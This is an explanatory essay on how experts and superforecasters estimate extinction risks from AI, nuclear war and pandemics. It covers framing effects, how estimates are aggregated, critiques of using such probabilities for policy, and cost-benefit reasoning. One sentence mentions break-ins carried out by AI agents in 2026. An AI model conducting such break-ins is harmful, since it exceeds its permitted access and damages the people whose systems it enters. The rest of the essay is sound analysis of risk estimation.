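Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and there is little evidence about how well anyone forecasts over decades. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser explains that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. Some of the clear ones were accurate. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. But population is relatively easy to forecast because it changes slowly, and demographers already knew how many people were alive and roughly how many children they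 were having.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. The nuclear result is some evidence that expertise can improve long-range forecasts. However, the researchers deliberately chose subjects that rarely change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and a catastrophe caused by new technology could be much less predictable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, concludes that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

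*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless prefers the superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to the experts'. One reason it gives is that superforecasters did better than academics in a survey about development projects, where they had to estimate the range in which a project's impact would fall. It acknowledges that this is very different from forecasting pandemics over a century. The tournament's scores, which came out later, show no such advantage. Another reason is that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an ordinary opinion will predict most people's answers well even without special knowledge of pathogens.

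A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which both did well in other competitions, give higher estimates of the risk from AI than the average superforecaster. He concedes that this is a tiny sample and that he may have noticed these examples because he agrees with them.

### Why did so few people change their minds?

Participants in the tournament were paid to argue with each other for four months, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. The organisers asked some of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly kept their old forecasts. On Metaculus, by contrast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in about a year.

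Some participants blame the tournament's format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more than most about AI, wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Others complained in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that written threads didn't suit such complicated subjects. One waited so long for replies that he forgot his own reasoning. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Dividing people into teams may also have made them more stubborn.

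The eight-week study of AI risk, which covered one subject and used video calls, avoided several of these problems. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the concerned group's median forecast fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics don't account for all of the concerned group's small change, since three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding and lack of effort therefore don't seem to be the main reasons the disagreement persisted.

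Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation. They think people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when there is little risk that they will soon be proved wrong. They report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit this explanation, which could apply to sceptics too. But the first would also fit if people sincerely believed that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s, since they would then make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

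The two sides also make different assumptions about how the world works. In the eight-week study, both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group tended to reason from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

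Such a general outlook would also explain why tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may know something that applies to all three dangers, for example that governments respond badly to warnings, or they may simply be more pessimistic than others. Their social circles could matter too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and in the later study both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. It is reasonable to learn from people one trusts, but similar estimates from friends who have influenced each other are not independent evidence.

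Some of this stubbornness may be reasonable, since an argument without new evidence shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. But each side also learned that intelligent, well-informed people disagreed with it by a factor of more than a hundred, which seems a good reason for both to become less confident. After reading the tournament's results, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which he said was as low as he could honestly go.

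### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The experiment with the odds of death by lightning was a follow-up to the tournament's public survey. In the original survey, the organisers asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In the follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten example probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

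The AI estimate fell 600,000-fold, though nothing about AI had changed. A natural way to say "unlikely but possible" is 1% or 2% on a percentage scale, but one in several million after a list of examples that includes lightning and presidents. The experiment changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more.

The examples of rare events probably made the second answer far too low, just as the percentage scale may have made the first too high. A risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year, roughly 2,000 times lower than the high estimate of 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical mammal species. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, which lowers their risk, but nuclear weapons add to it.

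Estimates of how the causes compare changed much less. Going by the medians, AI accounted for two fifths of the total risk in the first survey and half in the second. People may have a fairly steady opinion about how a risk compares with others even if they can't say whether it is 1 in 50 or 1 in 30 million.

Nobody knows how much of this applies to experts and superforecasters. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute argued that it probably affected them less, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be much smaller and still matter. A thousandfold drop would take the superforecasters' estimate for AI from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Until someone repeats the experiment with these groups, it is hard to treat the difference between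 a stated 0.1% and a stated 0.01% as meaningful.

### How wide is the spread?

A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI specialists gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The table covers all the tournament's participants. It leaves out answers of zero and gives each forecast for 2100 as a constant yearly risk.

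| Yearly risk of extinction | AI | Nuclear war | AI compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 11 million | 0.13 times as high |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 107,000 | 6 times |
| Median | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 78,000 | 10 times |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 830 | 1 in 4,800 | 6 times |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,900 | 11 times |

The 95th percentile is about 490,000 times the 5th for AI and about 5,800 times the 5th for nuclear war. There is no comparable row for engineered pandemics because the organisers left them out of the main tournament. The nearest evidence is the later survey about human-caused epidemics with 100,000 deaths, which are much milder and more familiar events than extinction. The middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

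When answers are this far apart, the choice of average can matter more than the choice of forecasters. Suppose three people give estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The median is 1%, and the arithmetic mean is 10.4%. A third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.4286. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.0163, or a probability of 1.6%. The next table shows what happens when one person changes her estimate.

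| Three estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 1% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 60% | 1% | 2.4% | 20.4% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 30% | 1% | 0.16% | 10.3% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, while the median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates, and a single zero would reduce it to zero, so analysts usually drop the zeros. In the tournament, that meant dropping seven answers on AI and ten on nuclear war, mostly from superforecasters, so the people most confident of survival had no influence on the result.

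The right way to combine the estimates depends on why people disagree. If the three have different but equally credible theories, the arithmetic mean is correct, because there is a one in three chance that the risk really is 30%. If they are making noisy guesses at the same number, the extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes, and the median or the geometric mean is safer. The median did well on the tournament's short-run questions, but those results can't show how to treat a few very high estimates for something that has never happened.

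The arithmetic mean is about nine times the median for AI and 16 times the median for nuclear war, although the difference in percentage points is larger for AI. Answers about AI are the most spread out, but nearly all the extra spread comes from people who gave it tiny probabilities, which hardly affect the mean. AI ranks above nuclear war on all three averages, but its lead falls from tenfold on the median to about sixfold on the other two.

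Published margins of error don't remove this problem. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' extinction estimate was surprisingly narrow, with its upper end only twice its lower end. Another replied that the interval describes uncertainty about what the median superforecaster would say. Asking ten times as many superforecasters would make it narrower, even if none of them knew more about the risk.

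## Can numbers resting on such different evidence be compared and used?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. But they think a government must give people a reason for restricting what they may do, and that a number nobody can justify doesn't count as one.

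A forecaster could try to justify the number with similar past cases, as a car insurer does. But nobody has built a superintelligent AI system, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution can show whether people would keep control of one. A forecaster could instead derive the number from a theory, which Narayanan and Kapoor think works for asteroids. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, so scientists can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. But the risk from AI depends on future inventions and how people govern them, and no accepted theory predicts either.

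Without similar cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record can't justify that trust for rare events. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, they would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score. A forecaster can therefore exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent record.

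They also suspect that scoring rules encourage exaggeration, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens. This can't have directly affected the extinction forecasts in the 2022 tournament, because the organisers rewarded people for predicting each other's answers instead.

### Do nuclear war and pandemics have the same problem?

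Seth Baum points out on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's website that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past events. This applies equally to extinction by nuclear war, an engineered pathogen or AI. The three risks differ in how much evidence there is about the steps that would come before extinction.

Analysts have 77 years without a nuclear war, a list of near misses and some data on false alarms, though they disagree about what these show. They also have a partial theory of the consequences. The asteroid calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor approve of uses data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky, and estimating the effect of soot from burning cities is a similar problem. But analysts can't use physics to predict whether a president will launch missiles or whether the last survivors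 will cooperate.

For engineered pandemics, analysts can count laboratory accidents and attacks, and epidemiologists can model how a disease spreads, but no theory predicts how deadly a pathogen designed by a skilled team could be. For AI, even the first step is in dispute, despite the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

Forecasts of all three risks are equally hard to score. We can't tell from anyone's track record whether 0.074% or 0.55% is the better estimate of the chance that nuclear war will cause extinction by 2100. So anyone who dismisses the AI figures for this reason should also dismiss the nuclear ones, and then can't claim that nuclear war is clearly more or less dangerous than AI.

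### What happens without a number?

Chappell (2024), in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, argues that rough estimates are better than none, because people who refuse to quantify something often end up counting it as zero. He was writing about charity and animal suffering, but governments also have to divide money between causes. A government that spends nothing on preventing AI catastrophes is acting as if the benefit were smaller than the cost. It may still think a catastrophe is possible but doubt that any available policy would work.

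Sometimes people have to decide before better evidence is available. In 1986 engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after take-off. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that there were no large statistical trials from which to calculate the risk. NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting, since waiting was also a decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk, but that belief is itself a claim about probability and faces the same objections as the forecasts they criticise. A reader of their essay added that, with the risk so uncertain, governments should also check that their policies would help if it turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof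 falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That rule is reasonable for a ban but less relevant to a choice between funding vaccine research and funding AI safety research, since neither restricts anyone.

Rough figures can help with a choice like that, because errors that affect every estimate equally don't change the ranking. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the extinction risk from AI at 38 times the risk from engineered pandemics, and specialists put it at three times. If a million dollars would remove the same fraction of either risk, spending it on AI would reduce the risk of extinction more, by both groups' estimates. If the money would remove four times as large a fraction of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk, spending it on pandemics would be better by the specialists' estimates, but spending it on AI would still be better by the superforecasters'. The two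 groups disagree about whether nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is more likely to cause extinction, so their estimates can't settle which of those should come first.

People also often put these numbers back into words badly, which loses the clarity that numbers are supposed to provide. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the risk from AI at only 15%. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, write that scientists consider the threat of a pandemic wiping out most human life "low, if not zero", and then cite Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, which is slightly more likely than rolling a double six.

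### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A tiny calculated risk raises a different problem, because the chance of an error in the calculation may be much greater than the risk it gives. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. If X is the catastrophe,

P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

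Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The first part of the formula gives about one in a billion and the second gives one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

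A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Experts make mistakes even when the stakes are obvious. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, when American scientists had expected 4 to 8 because their model left out most of the energy from one ingredient.

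Particle physics provides an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. A number that small can only be the chance of disaster assuming the relevant physics is right, and nobody can be anywhere near that sure of the physics.

The formula makes very low estimates for nuclear war hard to defend. Suppose climate and crop models imply that a war that killed a tenth of humanity would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to extinction. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the models have missed something important, such as a much longer winter, which would raise the chance of extinction to 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 900. A second argument for survival, with different weaknesses, would lower this estimate.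 If it also had a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be only 1%, and the overall chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000.

Small doubts about an argument hardly change larger estimates. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error can move a 10% estimate only to somewhere between 9.99% and 10.09%. But AI arguments warrant larger doubts, which can move an estimate either way. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk is flawed. If she would put the risk at 0.1% without the argument, her estimate falls to 2.6%, and if she would put it at 20%, her estimate rises to 12.5%. Such doubts also lower estimates close to 100%, because almost any alternative estimate is lower.

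The correction requires someone to guess how likely a flaw is and how likely a catastrophe would be if there were one, and no model can supply those guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that the second is especially hard to estimate. The formula is therefore better for showing that an estimate of one in a billion is overconfident than for finding the right number.

### Grading the methods

In their 2020 review, Beard and colleagues graded each method by four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Handling of uncertainty includes whether analysts can state how unsure they are and correct their biases. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can use the method, and utility is how much it helps policymakers. The grades are informal. They apply to methods rather than dangers, so the table matches them to the main methods analysts have used for each danger.

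| What analysts want to know | Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a nuclear war start? | Past record and near misses | Low | Low | High | Low |
| The same | Fault tree of false alarms | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| How many people would starve? | Climate and crop models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Will an engineered pandemic start, and how many would it kill? | Accident rates and power laws | Low | Low | High | Low |
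| Will AI cause a catastrophe? | One analyst's judgment, such as Carlsmith's | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| The same | Surveys of researchers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Will AI or nuclear war cause extinction? | Structured discussion, as in the 2022 tournament | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Surveys about AI get a better grade for rigour than calculations about engineered pandemics because the grade measures how well a method uses the evidence. A good survey can make excellent use of what respondents know even if they know very little. The high grades for nuclear war cover only the famine, not whether survivors would rebuild.

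Beard and colleagues thought structured discussion could improve on the simple surveys that dominated research on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried structured discussion twice, and both times the two sides still disagreed widely at the end.

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that better analyses would require large investments. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that rigorous methods tend to be less accessible, but think researchers could easily make their work both more rigorous and more accessible. Some improvements would require almost no investment, such as explaining the reasoning and how uncertain it is. In their original review, they suggest that people avoid doing this because it makes them look less credible. They also criticise Hellman for openly choosing evidence about nuclear war that wouldn't make him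 seem alarmist.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Someone drawing a ball from a bag in which one in 100 is black might put the chance of drawing black at 1%, and someone guessing at the risk from AI might also say 1%. The first person has no reason to change her answer, but the second might change his to 0.1% or 10% after a week's reading. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses words such as "likely" for the probability of a finding and a separate confidence scale for the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Beard and colleagues recommend this practice.

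Another approach is to give an imprecise probability, with a lower and an upper limit and no preferred figure in between. *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) assesses a version of this. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence about how well people adapt might support a 30% chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% chance that it doesn't. The other 60% stays unassigned because the evidence doesn't favour either outcome. The chance of survival is therefore between 30% and 90%.

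For nuclear war, an analyst might put the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity at 4% to 8%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying the two low figures together, and then the two high ones, gives a total risk of 0.004% to 0.8%. Beard and colleagues warn that this method can overstate the uncertainty, because two independent estimates are unlikely to be at their extremes together. But the same pessimism may well affect both estimates here, in which case the warning matters less.

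Someone still has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include in a range. The reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave answers from 1 in 5 million to more than 77%, and a range that wide excludes almost nothing. Bates preferred to show a whole distribution, in which the risk from AI was more likely than not to be below 3%. A distribution contains more information than a range, but its author has to say how likely each value is without the knowledge needed to do so.

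### Do new dangers seem worse than they are?

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". For example, people drive more often than they fly and wrongly think flying is more dangerous. Hammitt says AI causes great concern because people don't understand it or feel in control of it. The same tendency could make people too relaxed about nuclear war, which has been possible for longer than most of them have been alive.

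But unfamiliarity can't be the main reason experts worry about AI. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction, compared with 2% from experts in other fields. Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, complains in Broad and Metz's article that too many thinkers on the subject interpret everything through a story more than a decade old, but that would be a different bias from unfamiliarity.

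Familiarity with ordinary outbreaks may lead even specialists to underrate extraordinary ones, and some may keep quiet about them to protect their reputations. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They tended to dispute that this could happen. When he challenged them to give a fundamental reason why not, only one still said it was impossible, because public health measures would always prevent it. The specialists were still unwilling to be quoted, because they thought that even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

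### When does the exact number matter?

Suppose a policy would remove one hundredth of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100, and governments are willing to pay $1 million to prevent one death. The table counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today.

| Risk of extinction by AI | Deaths prevented on average | Worth $1 billion? | Worth $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI specialists) | 2.5 million | Yes | Yes |
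| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 310,000 | Yes | No |
| 0.01% (invented) | 8,200 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 5 million (Thorstad) | 16 | No | No |

If the policy costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1 in 82,000, so specialists and superforecasters could both support it without settling their disagreement. If it costs $1 trillion, the risk has to be above 1.2%, which is between the two groups' medians, so the decision depends on which group one believes.

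These answers also depend on the assumption that the policy removes a hundredth of the risk. If restricting AI would make a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a higher estimate of the risk would strengthen the case against restrictions. People who disagree about whether a policy helps or harms won't settle their argument by agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

Some policies are worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is zero. A reusable respirator for everyone alive, at 50 cents per person a year, would cost $4.1 billion a year. If there is a 2.6% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 25 million people, the average toll is 650,000 deaths a year. Preventing 1% of those deaths would be worth $6.5 billion a year if each death prevented is valued at $1 million. Any protection against an engineered pathogen would be an additional benefit.

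If the calculation includes the 10^30 or more people who might live in the distant future, even Thorstad's 1 in 5 million would justify almost any expense. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) quotes Chappell's argument that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. Thorstad objects that nobody is entitled to assume the 1%. A future that large requires the yearly danger to fall soon, perhaps by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stay low for a million years or longer. He says anyone can invent a story with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would give a probability below 10^−100.

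Chappell answered that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove the 1%, and that the story about carols is far less credible. He is right that a small chance of a vast loss can matter more than a large chance of a modest one. But a decision based on that depends on how many people will live in the distant future, and there is even less evidence about that than about extinction by 2100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of most published figures, though not of Thorstad's. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the lives of people already born are enough to justify the $1 billion policy.
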